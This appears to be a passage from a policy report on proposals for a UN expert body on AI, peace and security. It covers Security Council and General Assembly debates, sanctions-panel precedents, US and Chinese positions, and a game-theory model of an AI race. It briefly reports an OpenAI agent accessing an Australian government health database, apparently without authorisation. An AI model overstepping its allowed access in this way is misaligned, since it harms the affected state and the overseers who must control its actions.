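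Guterres made several requests, as Xinhua and Yeni Şafak reported:

- common baselines for frontier AI systems, with common methods to evaluate and verify their risks;
- a multilateral framework for managing those risks, with credible and independent oversight;
- direct lines of communication between countries, to prevent misunderstandings and escalation;
- accountability for the companies that build AI;
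- negotiations on a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons;
- human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

In his speech, Guterres told governments to build their cooperation through the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel. Both exclude military AI, although the first danger he described was AI on the battlefield, including software that helps select targets. An expert group on peace and security could cover military AI, but he is not reported to have asked for one.

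China's ambassador, Fu Cong, came closest to agreeing with him. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that Fu wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing technology worldwide, and that he warned against "erecting technological barriers" and stretching the idea of national security too far. Xinhua's Chinese-language account, *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026), adds that he said AI must always stay under human control, and that governments in a crisis should stay calm and leave room for diplomacy because technology shortens the time for decisions. Neither account mentions any Chinese commitment to joint testing or independent oversight, the parts of Guterres's request that would require China to disclose information.

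Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, replied that the UN Charter, international law and the responsibility of states remain as relevant as ever. He added that no form of AI can replace people in building trust between the parties to a conflict, according to TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*. Few people would dispute this, and it doesn't commit Russia to anything.

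The positions of the other permanent members are clearer from earlier meetings. The United States rejected global governance of AI in September 2025 and a global regulator in September 2026. France signed Slovenia's statement but warned that the Council should work with other processes. Britain and France saw uses for AI in peacekeeping, especially in early warning and data analysis.

### The General Assembly's work on military AI

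The General Assembly has moved further, because no state can veto its resolutions. In December 2024 it adopted its first resolution on military AI, 79/239, by 159 votes to 2 (Russia and North Korea), with 5 abstentions. In it, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, which led to his report of June 2025.

In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a second resolution, 80/58, which set up the informal exchanges. The United States had voted for the first resolution under Biden but voted against this one under Trump. Votes in favour still rose from 159 to 167.

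Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 and that the United States did not attend. Government and academic experts described how armies use AI. One example was the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026. Many participants feared that such systems leave too little time for human judgement.

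Participants considered responses ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, and the meeting reached no consensus. Most participants agreed that more consultations would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states prepare follow-up steps for the Assembly's autumn session. Klare calls the meeting the first of its kind under UN auspices, so this may be a fair result for three days. But it did not set up a group that could examine a targeting system or settle a disagreement about what such a system does.

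The Assembly deals with autonomous weapons separately. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for them, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. China and eight other states abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The following month, states met in Geneva to decide whether to start such negotiations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where every decision needs consensus. Russia delayed the agenda on the first day by objecting to observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations. By the end of the week, a push by about 100 countries for a binding treaty had failed, Global Issues reported.

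A single government can stop a meeting in Geneva before it begins. In the General Assembly in New York, a majority can outvote the United States and Russia, but it cannot make governments that object attend or share what they know.

### Five gaps at the Council

Researchers at New York University examined why so much discussion had changed so little. In September 2026 they identified five gaps, in the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*:

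1. The Council lacks structured access to technical expertise. It may hear a famous scientist for ten minutes and receive no assessment afterwards.
2. It does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries. Members could spend a meeting on drone strikes in a civil war, for example, without asking whether software had picked the targets.
3. Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for harm that involves AI.
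4. Members have not worked out when AI could create a "threat to the peace" under Article 39 of the UN Charter. The Council must find such a threat, or a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, before it can impose sanctions or authorise force.
5. The Council has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as preventing conflicts, mediation, peacekeeping and monitoring sanctions.

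The proposed body could help most with the first three. The third is the hardest because technical evidence alone can't settle it. Security Council Report explains that investigators may trace a cyberattack to a device or network without learning who ordered it. To hold a state responsible under international law, they must also show a clear connection between the state and the attack, such as control, funding, or knowledge that the attackers were using its territory. Scientists could help trace the attack, but showing a state's connection to it usually depends on intelligence that governments keep to themselves.

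A decision under Article 39 is political as well as legal. Experts could tell the Council that an AI agent had shut down hospitals in two countries and might do so again, but the members would decide whether that threatened peace. Filling the fifth gap is mainly a job for the UN's own staff.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation judges that a dedicated subsidiary body, or even a new agenda item, would need a consensus among the permanent members that "does not currently exist". It advises the Council to adapt what it already has, for instance by holding recurring briefings on AI and having its existing expert groups watch for violations that involve technology. The center thinks the Council has most of the mechanisms for this but lacks the political will. It expects permanent members to resist any limits on their own military AI, and suggests starting with AI tools for peacekeeping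 and prevention because fewer governments object to those.

Events since then fit this judgement. Latvia and Greece got an expert group within weeks by keeping it informal, and the debate in November was about resolving conflicts. But the advice could also let permanent members spend years discussing better logistics for peacekeepers and point to those discussions when anyone asks about targeting.

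The researchers also argue that the Council's debates matter in themselves. When states keep repeating a phrase such as "meaningful human control", they may gradually create customary international law, which arises from what states do and what they believe the law requires. This is possible but slow, since courts look for general practice as well as words. It would also be hard to argue that a new custom binds the United States or Russia while both use the technology and vote against rules for it.

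### Five ways to create the body

Supporters of the proposed body can choose among three UN authorities, two of which offer more than one way to create it. The main trade-off is between how easy the body would be to create and what information it could demand.

| Route | Who decides | Who can block it | Who pays | What information it could demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group appointed by the Secretary-General | The Secretary-General | No state formally, though donors can refuse money | Mostly voluntary donors | None |
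| New body of the General Assembly | A majority of states that vote, or two-thirds if the Assembly treats the matter as an important question | No single state | UN budget, donors or both | None; it can ask |
| Wider mandate for the Scientific Panel | The General Assembly, as above | No single state | UN budget and the Panel's donors | None; it can ask |
| Subsidiary body of the Security Council | Nine of the 15 members, with no permanent member against | Any permanent member | UN budget | Whatever the Council orders states to provide |
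| Informal expert group of the Council | The members that wish to take part | Nobody, but members can stay away | Members' own missions | None |

Only the Council could give the body a right to information. In 2004, it ordered every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and called on governments to report what they had done. It later added a group of experts to help review the reports. A similar resolution could require states to report serious AI incidents, and states could in turn require their companies to report them. But any permanent member could veto such a resolution, and four of them had not joined Slovenia's statement.

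Supporters of a body on AI could try to avoid a veto by having the Security Council treat its creation as a procedural decision, which the Charter exempts from the veto. In 1959, a majority treated the creation of a subcommittee on Laos as procedural, over the Soviet Union's protest. However, the great powers had declared in 1945 that the veto covers decisions to open an investigation. A government overruled this way would also have good reason to refuse to help the resulting body.

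### How sanctions panels gather evidence

The Council already has experts who investigate secretive governments and armed groups. When it imposes sanctions, it usually creates a committee of all 15 members and a panel of about four to eight independent specialists in subjects such as arms, finance and shipping. The Secretary-General appoints the specialists after consulting the committee, and the UN's regular budget pays for them. They report to the committee, which normally publishes their findings.

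Council resolutions urge states to cooperate with the panels, but the experts cannot search a building or force a witness to speak. They write to governments, banks and shipping companies, buy satellite images, study customs records and interview witnesses. They also inspect seized goods if a government admits them. Governments pass them intelligence too, which the experts try to confirm with other sources because a government may have its own motives for sharing it. They normally offer people a chance to reply before accusing them.

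The panel on North Korea, created in 2009, included an expert from each permanent member. It became good at tracing cyberattacks as well as cargo. In March 2024 it reported that it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. That work is probably the closest existing model for UN experts investigating an AI-assisted attack. It also shows that a UN group can attribute cyberattacks, though these experts had many years to study the same suspect.

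The same month, Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. Russia wanted the sanctions themselves to have an end date, but it also had a more obvious interest in closing the panel, whose experts were examining evidence that North Korea had supplied Russia with weapons for the war in Ukraine. Some of them went to Kharkiv to inspect missile debris. The panel closed on 30 April 2024. The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries later set up their own monitoring team. It can investigate without risking a veto, but it has no Chinese or Russian members, so Beijing and Moscow can easily dismiss it.

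The Mali panel ended in much the same way. In August 2023 its experts reported that Malian soldiers and their foreign security partners, presumably Russia's Wagner group, had used violence against women to spread terror. Mali's government asked the Council to lift the sanctions, and Russia vetoed the resolution that would have extended both the sanctions and the panel.

Permanent members can also obstruct a panel without closing it. Sanctions committees work by consensus, so any member can delay an expert's appointment or the publication of a report. In 2010 diplomats said China was trying to stop the release of a report about Chinese ammunition found in Darfur. In 2018 the United States accused Russia of pressing the North Korea panel to change its findings on Russian violations, and then blocked the altered report.

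A Council panel on AI would run into this problem quickly, because the permanent members include the countries with the strongest AI companies and several of the most active cyber forces. If the panel blamed one of them in a report, it might not be allowed to publish another. The Council could reduce this risk by giving the panel a long mandate or letting it publish without the committee's approval, but the permanent members would have to accept those terms at the start.

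### The Assembly and the Scientific Panel

The body's mandate would be safer with the General Assembly, where no single government could end it. Under the Charter, recommendations on international peace and security need two-thirds of the states that vote. The resolutions on military AI and on the effects of nuclear war all passed by much larger majorities.

The United States and China could not vote the body down, but its funding would give them leverage over it. The United States is supposed to pay 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget and China about 20 per cent, and the General Assembly usually settles budgets by consensus. Supporters could rely on donors instead, as the Scientific Panel does, but a group that examined incidents between rival powers would look less independent if all its money came from one side's allies.

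Widening the Scientific Panel's mandate would cost less, but the General Assembly has no right to military records and so cannot give the Panel one.

Findings from either Assembly body could still reach the Council. The Charter allows the Assembly to draw the Council's attention to situations likely to endanger peace, and any member state can write to the Council about a dispute. The Council can also invite anyone it considers competent to brief it. If a permanent member objects to a speaker, the others can call a procedural vote, which passes with nine votes and cannot be vetoed.

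This last route takes little effort and is already available. The Council's president for the month could invite Bengio and Ressa to present the Scientific Panel's brief on AI agents. The Latvian and Greek group could also ask for a written assessment before each relevant meeting, which would give diplomats something to question the speakers about. But these arrangements depend on who holds the presidency, and elected members leave the Council after two years. Latvia's term ends in December 2027.

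As a small remedy for this turnover, Security Council Report proposes that UN staff keep an "aide memoire", a running record of the language on technology that the Council has already agreed on. New members could then build on old texts instead of starting the argument again.

### A group appointed by the next Secretary-General

The Secretary-General could act fastest, and could choose experts who have worked on early warning or targeting and define their subject without the non-military limit. Article 99 of the Charter lets the Secretary-General bring any matter that may threaten peace to the Council's attention, so he or she could present urgent findings from the experts without waiting for a friendly presidency.

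Getting a subject before the Council does not guarantee a decision. In December 2023, Guterres invoked Article 99 over the war in Gaza, and two days later the United States vetoed the resulting ceasefire resolution.

Chemical weapons investigations are a better precedent. Since the late 1980s the Secretary-General has been able to send experts to investigate alleged chemical attacks at the request of any member state. In August 2013 a team led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström was in Damascus when rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people nearby. On 16 September the team reported clear and convincing evidence of sarin, though its mandate did not allow it to say who had fired the rockets. On 27 September the Council unanimously ordered Syria to give up its chemical weapons.

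The experts' evidence made it much harder to deny that the attack had happened. But the United States and Russia had agreed on the plan for Syria's weapons two days before the report came out, and without that agreement a veto would have been likely. The Council later created a separate group to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia vetoed its renewal in autumn 2017, when the group was about to blame the Syrian government for another sarin attack.

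The Secretary-General could copy the Sellström team for AI by keeping a list of specialists and laboratories, and sending a team from it when a state asked for help after an attack. The team would report what the software did and leave others to assign blame. The state could show the team its damaged systems, which would avoid part of the secrecy problem, but the company that built the AI would still need to share its records. The chemical investigators also had decades of agreed methods for identifying sarin, while no comparable method exists for determining why an AI agent acted as it did.

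Guterres's departure affects this route more than any other. A group appointed in his last weeks would depend on a successor who had not chosen its members or raised its money. In Barbados, he gave states a year to develop a framework on AI risk, and almost all of that year falls in his successor's term.

The Council recommends a candidate for Secretary-General to the General Assembly, and each permanent member can veto the choice. At the start of November, the Council was still planning straw polls and Türkiye had just nominated the diplomat Feridun Sinirlioglu, Yeni Şafak reported. With no successor chosen, nobody could commit the office to the proposed body. Candidates also had a reason to avoid the subject, since a clear promise to create such a group might have lost them American or Russian support.

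The new Secretary-General will be freer after taking office on 1 January 2027, but may want the same governments' support for the UN's budget and a second term. A small team with a narrow task, such as examining AI incidents at a state's request, would provoke less opposition than a standing commission on military AI. The team could also start before the General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact, so governments would have some work to judge when they decide whether to give it a permanent mandate.

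## Why American and Chinese participation matters

Supporters want the United States and China to take part, even though a Secretary-General could appoint experts on AI and peace without asking either country, and the General Assembly could outvote both. The two countries build most of the technology and hold much of the evidence. Each has a veto in the Security Council, and neither is likely to restrain itself unless it expects the other to do the same. These reasons call for different kinds of participation, from sending scientists to accepting limits, and the proposed body could do without some kinds more easily than others.

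### Who builds the leading systems

Companies train the largest AI models on supercomputers that link tens of thousands of specialised chips. In 2025, 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. American institutions produced 59 "notable" AI models that year, Chinese institutions produced 35 and the rest of the world produced 13, so the two countries accounted for about 88 per cent of the total. Private companies produced 91 per cent of all the notable models.

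These figures cover only the machines that researchers know about, so a secret military data centre would not appear in them. They also record where a machine is rather than who uses it, so computers in Virginia count as American even if a French company rents them. The leading models are almost all American or Chinese, but the list of notable models also includes many less capable ones.

China's models are closer to America's in performance than China's share of computing power suggests. Stanford University's latest AI Index found that the two countries' models were taking turns at the top of the main tests, according to an April 2026 summary by the South Korean news site Digital Today. The United States still led in capital, infrastructure and chips. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that his country was ahead "by a lot", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings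 Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Even if he is right, Chinese systems are good enough that a study of AI and war would have to include them.

This dominance would matter most for an agreement to slow or limit frontier AI, which would achieve little if either country refused to join. It matters less for an advisory body, because scientists do not need a supercomputer to review research. Many Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so anyone with suitable computers can download and test the models. Most of the leading American models are available only through their makers' services. The proposed body could therefore test many Chinese models without Beijing's help, but it would often need a company's permission to test an American model thoroughly. These tests would not show how an army had adapted a model.

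Published weights also limit what the two governments could achieve on their own. Once a model's weights are public, its developer has almost no way to prevent misuse, and other people can remove its safeguards. An agreement on frontier AI would need the United States and China, but it might also need the Netherlands and Taiwan, which control parts of the chip supply. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines and Taiwan's TSMC makes the most advanced chips, and each has at least 80 per cent of its market. The Netherlands, under American pressure, has already restricted some of ASML's sales to China.

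### Who holds the evidence

American officials have been getting earlier access to new models. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. In June Trump signed an executive order under which companies can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. The order does not specify what officials should test for (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and another security agency in charge, and officials will use a classified process to decide which models to cover. The US government may soon know more about unreleased American models than any other government, but it might be unable to share much of that knowledge with a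 UN panel.

Chinese regulators also hold unpublished evidence, because companies must pass a security assessment before they offer many kinds of chatbot to the public. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for testing AI models. A shared method would help the proposed body compare results from different countries, but the invitation does not commit Chinese companies to disclose their results.

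A UN group can get some evidence without either government's participation. The Scientific Panel wrote its brief on the Hugging Face breach from the companies' disclosures and outside research, although the United States had voted against appointing the Panel's members. Companies are sometimes more willing to talk to the UN than their government is. At the Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face described AI's rapid progress as a source of risk, according to Xinhua, while the White House representative rejected new global controls.

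A country affected by an AI incident has some evidence of its own. On the day of that meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia could have shown UN experts its own records without asking the US government, and those records might have revealed what the agent did inside the database. But only OpenAI would have known what task it had given the agent and how the agent had reasoned.

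Individual scholars can also take part when their governments stay away. The contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) include Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment in Washington. Neither speaks for a government. Scholars like them can explain published research and debate a draft, but they cannot share an intelligence agency's files.

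The two governments' cooperation is therefore hardest to replace for military systems. Even with commercial AI, a government could stop a willing company from sharing its security records.

### What their vetoes can block

The Security Council veto is a weaker reason to single out the United States and China. Russia, Britain and France also have it, and none of the five could use it against a body created by the General Assembly or the Secretary-General.

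The veto would matter later, if experts found a danger that called for a binding order. For example, the Council might want to punish a government that used an AI agent to attack a hospital. According to Xinhua, the five permanent members held very different positions at the September meeting. France's foreign minister, who chaired it, wanted states to write rules together at the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. Britain's foreign secretary wanted AI companies to be more transparent. Russia's deputy ambassador thought each state should decide how to keep AI under human control, and that any international talks should be between governments and work by consensus.

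American and Chinese members could make a finding harder for their governments to dismiss, but either government could still use its veto. Russia had an expert on the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and it vetoed the panel's renewal anyway.

### Why neither wants to hold back alone

The fourth reason concerns what each power expects of the other. A simple game shows how expert advice might change those expectations. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

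Suppose that two rival governments must each choose between restraint and racing to build more dangerous AI systems:

- If both restrain themselves, each gets 3.
- If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.
- If both race, each gets 1.
- If anyone races, there is also a probability *p* of a disaster that costs both governments 10.

On average, the possible disaster takes 10 × *p* away from both sides whenever anyone races. That cost is 0.5 if *p* is 0.05 and 2 if *p* is 0.2. One government's average results are then as follows:

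| Risk of disaster | Its own choice | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.05 | Restraint | 3 | −0.5 |
| *p* = 0.05 | Racing | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| *p* = 0.2 | Restraint | 3 | −2 |
| *p* = 0.2 | Racing | 2 | −1 |

At the lower risk, each government does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 0.5 each, although they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

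At the higher risk, a government's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it expects restraint, it does better to restrain itself, which is worth 3, than to race, which is worth 2. If it expects the rival to race, it does better to race too, since it loses 1 by racing and 2 by restraining itself. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable outcomes, and each government has to guess which one will occur. The change happens at *p* = 0.1, where racing alone and mutual restraint are both worth 3.

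Suppose both governments at first believe that the risk is 0.05, and a panel then persuades them that it is 0.2. Mutual restraint becomes possible. But if the panel persuades only one of them, the other will still race regardless. The persuaded government can foresee this, so it races too, even though it now believes that racing is very dangerous.

The best argument for having American and Chinese scientists write an assessment together is that each government needs both a convincing report and some reason to think the other has read and believed it. A report by American scientists alone would not give Washington much confidence about what Beijing believes.

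Even with a shared assessment, the two governments would still have to trust each other. In this game, restraint is the better choice for a government only if it thinks the chance that its rival will also show restraint is greater than 1/(10*p*). That threshold is 50 per cent when *p* is 0.2 and 20 per cent when *p* is 0.5. The governments need less trust as the danger grows, but they always need some.

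Unlike a risk assessment, verification can help two governments keep to a deal even if they disagree about the danger. If each side could see at once that the other had started to race, and could immediately do the same, neither would gain by breaking the agreement. A government that did so would give up a payoff of 3 for the payoff when both race, which is only 0.5 even at the lower risk. Seismologists gave governments a way to check a nuclear test ban, but nobody has a similarly reliable way to check what an AI laboratory is training. Helping to develop one might be more useful than another report on how dangerous AI is.

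The result also depends heavily on the numbers assumed. Trump told the General Assembly, "Whoever wins, superintelligence wins," using the word he now prefers to "artificial intelligence". A leader who believed that might value racing alone at 10 instead of 4, and would then race against a restrained rival unless the risk of disaster was above 70 per cent. Scientists can tell a government how likely a disaster is, but they have no special authority on how much it should value winning.

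The game also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If each racing government instead had an independent 20 per cent chance of causing the disaster, two racing governments would create a 36 per cent chance. Against a rival that races, the average payoff would then be −2.6 for racing and −2 for restraint, so a government would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. The proposed body could study whether a second racer adds much risk, which is partly a technical question.

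An honest panel might also conclude that the danger is small, which in this game would be a reason to race. More probably, its members would not agree on an estimate. The Scientific Panel gave none for loss of control, and LeCun and Bengio would be unlikely to accept the same figure. American and Chinese experts might more easily agree on which failures have already happened and which safeguards would have stopped them.

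### The American position

The United States had doubts about a UN role in AI before Trump returned to office. Lynch (2024) reports in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* that the Biden administration called a new panel premature in its response to the Advisory Body, and repeated this in a confidential paper it gave foreign governments in April 2024. Biden's officials accepted that the UN could help countries reach consensus, but did not think it should be at the centre of international work on AI. They wanted existing agencies to do more. For example, the Food and Agriculture Organization could study AI and food security, and the World Meteorological Organization could study the use of AI in weather forecasts.

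Biden's diplomats were willing to work through the General Assembly. A month before the paper, they had led negotiations on its resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which more than 120 countries co-sponsored. That December, they also voted for the Assembly's first resolution on military AI. Their main complaint was about duplication, which a body with a clearly separate job could have avoided.

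The Trump administration objects on principle to UN control over AI. In autumn 2025 it voted against the second resolution on military AI, which led only to three days of informal exchanges. In its *Explanation of vote*, the US delegation promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It argued that the resolution could lead to a global system with centralised control over a critical technology and American soldiers. It also said it welcomed talks on the subject with other countries, provided they took place outside the UN.

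The General Assembly voted on the Scientific Panel's members on 12 February 2026, at Washington's request. It approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member because of his links to a state-owned bank. Several close American allies, including Israel, South Korea, Australia and Canada, joined an EU statement welcoming the Panel.

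The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She asked the UN to focus on its "core missions" of international peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. According to Newsday, she said that authoritarian governments might use international bodies to spread their vision of "controlled surveillance societies", and that Washington would work with "like-minded nations" instead.

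The United States has since built such a group. In June 2026 it and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips and AI. But it has still taken part in the UN's civilian talks. A White House adviser spoke at the Global Dialogue in July, promoting AI adoption and economic growth.

In September Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States supported international dialogue on new technologies but would not let it "drift" towards global governance. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) noted that Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping within days of the speech. The two governments then agreed to talk directly about AI.

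### Is there an opening for the proposed body?

Lovelace's request could be read as supporting a body on AI and peace, since such a body would serve the first of the core missions she named. She objected to the Scientific Panel "as currently constituted", so a different group might be acceptable. An advisory body also would not be the "global regulator" that Kratsios rejected.

When Lovelace asked the UN to concentrate on peace and security, she can hardly have meant that it should start assessing American targeting software. That would conflict with the administration's position on military AI. A few months earlier, American diplomats had described a few days of informal talks as a step towards control of their armed forces.

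The United States may be more open to UN discussion of cyberattacks. In the same statement in which they rejected the military resolution, the American diplomats said they were pleased to join the consensus on a cyber security resolution. They recognised the UN's new permanent forum on that subject, provided it did not add "exorbitant" costs to the UN budget. The United States would evidently accept a UN forum on hostile uses of computers, as long as it is cheap and governments control it.

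A proposal to suit the Trump administration would therefore have to be small and leave out armed forces. It might be a list of specialists who help a country find out what an AI agent did to its computers, with no recommendations on regulation. Supporters could publish the reasons for choosing each expert, since Lovelace had complained about a "non-transparent" selection. Even this might fail, since Washington refused to back the latest International AI Safety Report. The body would also leave out early warning and targeting, the subjects the Scientific Panel is least suited to cover.

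### The Chinese position

China has consistently said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. At the opening of talks on the Global Digital Compact in April 2024, one of its diplomats wanted the process to respect national sovereignty, be "member state-driven" and work by consensus. China voted for the Scientific Panel's members in February 2026 and asked them to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) as a core issue. According to the Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), Beijing does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN.

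China's ambassador, Fu Cong, went further at the Security Council that September. He accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" through monopoly, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He called for more open-source AI and said technology giants should accept legal regulation and public oversight. He warned that rival technology blocs could end up with incompatible standards, which would endanger global security. In November he told the Council that China opposed using a technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty, Xinhua reported.

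China's record on military AI is more cautious than these speeches. It voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject and did not oppose the second, but it abstained in October 2026 on the call for negotiations on autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: it is lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways its makers did not expect. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features, so a ban covering only such weapons would restrict China very little.

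China has also stayed out of some voluntary commitments. It endorsed a general call for responsible military AI at a summit in The Hague in 2023, but not the more detailed document from the next summit in Seoul in 2024. At a third summit, in Spain in February 2026, neither China nor the United States signed the declaration.

### China's new AI organisation

China has praised the UN but has also set up its own AI organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries later that year. On 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will be based, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos.

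The members commit to upholding the purposes of the UN Charter and to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xi presented the organisation as an answer to requests from the global South. Guterres attended the signing and told a conference in Shanghai the next day that the organisation was a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had launched in 2023, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that a handful of countries could not govern AI.

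Tanner and colleagues see an ambition to build an alternative set of institutions. That is plausible, because a government that wants the UN to be the main channel would not obviously need another organisation in its own largest city. Supporters can reply that the UN already works alongside many separate organisations, and that the new one could train officials and share technology while the UN deals with rules and risks. So far there is little evidence beyond the agreement and the speeches.

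Some governments do not want to choose between Washington and Beijing. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and the Chinese organisation in July. Kazakhstan's president told the Shanghai conference that the Chinese organisation could become a leading international institution. A UN body that both powers tolerated might suit countries like Kazakhstan better than membership of two rival groups.

### Doubts about Beijing's motives

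Western governments and campaigners often suspect that China likes the UN because governments have more power there than companies or campaigners do. Lynch reported that during the talks on the Global Digital Compact, a coalition of civil society groups warned that authoritarian states were using the process to promote a "state-controlled digital world". Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, pointed to a draft that described a "free, universal and secure" internet, a phrase China often uses, instead of the more usual "open, global and interoperable".

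These concerns would also apply to the proposed body. If it worked by consensus among governments, Beijing could remove any finding about Chinese cyberattacks. China's emphasis on capacity-building could also draw attention away from dangerous systems, though other governments share that emphasis. When the organisers of the Global Dialogue consulted widely before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Many poorer countries want training and computers for their own reasons.

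Some of China's arguments may be right even though they serve its interests. Fu had an obvious reason to attack technological barriers, since American restrictions on chip exports hurt Chinese companies, but incompatible safety standards could still be a real problem. The United States has its own interests too, and little reason to welcome limits if it believes it is winning.

Disclosure would be a better test of Beijing's intentions than its speeches. China could let UN experts examine an incident that involved a Chinese company, or have its laboratories publish their tests of models that foreign institutes were also testing. Either step would require China to give something up, unlike voting for a panel of independent scientists.

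### What other states gain without one of the powers

A body without the United States or China would still have some use, because most UN members have few experts and want advice for themselves. The Scientific Panel reports that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

The big companies' tests also leave out some of what these countries need to know. Current models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. In a crisis, forging an order in one of those languages with a public model might be easier than officials expect. Researchers in these countries could test this themselves without needing approval from Washington or Beijing.

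Independent advice could also help a country decide whether to join a dispute. Suppose the United States blamed China for shutting down a port and asked its allies to impose sanctions. Today, a smaller ally would have to rely mainly on American intelligence. If UN experts had examined the port's computers, the ally could at least compare their findings with the American account, even if no Chinese official had helped.

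Some evidence suggests that governments value what the UN already offers. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. In June, the EU's members congratulated the Scientific Panel's co-chairs and looked forward to their first report, according to the European Union's *EU Statement* (2026). Tanner and colleagues summarised a private event where policy specialists discussed the Geneva meeting. More than one participant called the meeting the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape how the world governs AI, though others found the talks abstract.

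All of this shows interest, but nobody has yet shown that the Scientific Panel's report, which is only five months old, changed a government's decision. Experts quoted in CyberScoop's *UN seeks to build consensus on ‘safe, secure and trustworthy’ AI* in September 2025 expected little from the new bodies. Pavlina Pavova, who works on cyber policy for the UN, thought they could build confidence "at best" because they had no enforcement power. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis predicted a limited impact because the countries that use AI most might resent advice from those that use it least. Tiffany Saade, who advises the Lebanese government on AI, answered that people in the countries that use AI least will have to live with it too, but she also thought leading governments and companies would need incentives to follow the UN's advice.

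Lewis's comparison fits rules on how to build AI better than it fits advice on the dangers of war. Passengers have a strong interest in knowing whether the brakes work, even if they cannot make the driver repair them. A body that one power boycotted could still inform other countries about the safety of commercial systems, but it would probably do little to make the two powers trust each other.

The effects would also depend on which power stayed out. If China joined and the United States did not, American officials would call the body a tool of authoritarian governments, and its experts would find it harder to get information from American companies. If only the United States joined, Beijing could dismiss the body as another Western bloc. Appointing independent scientists from both countries would make either charge less convincing. The two Americans on the Scientific Panel have kept their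 seats although their government voted against the appointments. An academic can likewise serve on a body about peace despite their government's opposition if the work does not depend on secret files.

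## The US–China talks and the planned incident channel

American and Chinese officials have been discussing AI with each other outside the UN since 2024. In September 2026 their governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The agreement is only a few sentences long, and in mid-November the channel was not yet working.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

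Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials held one round while Biden was in office, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology companies and repeated their case for governing AI through the UN. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another round.

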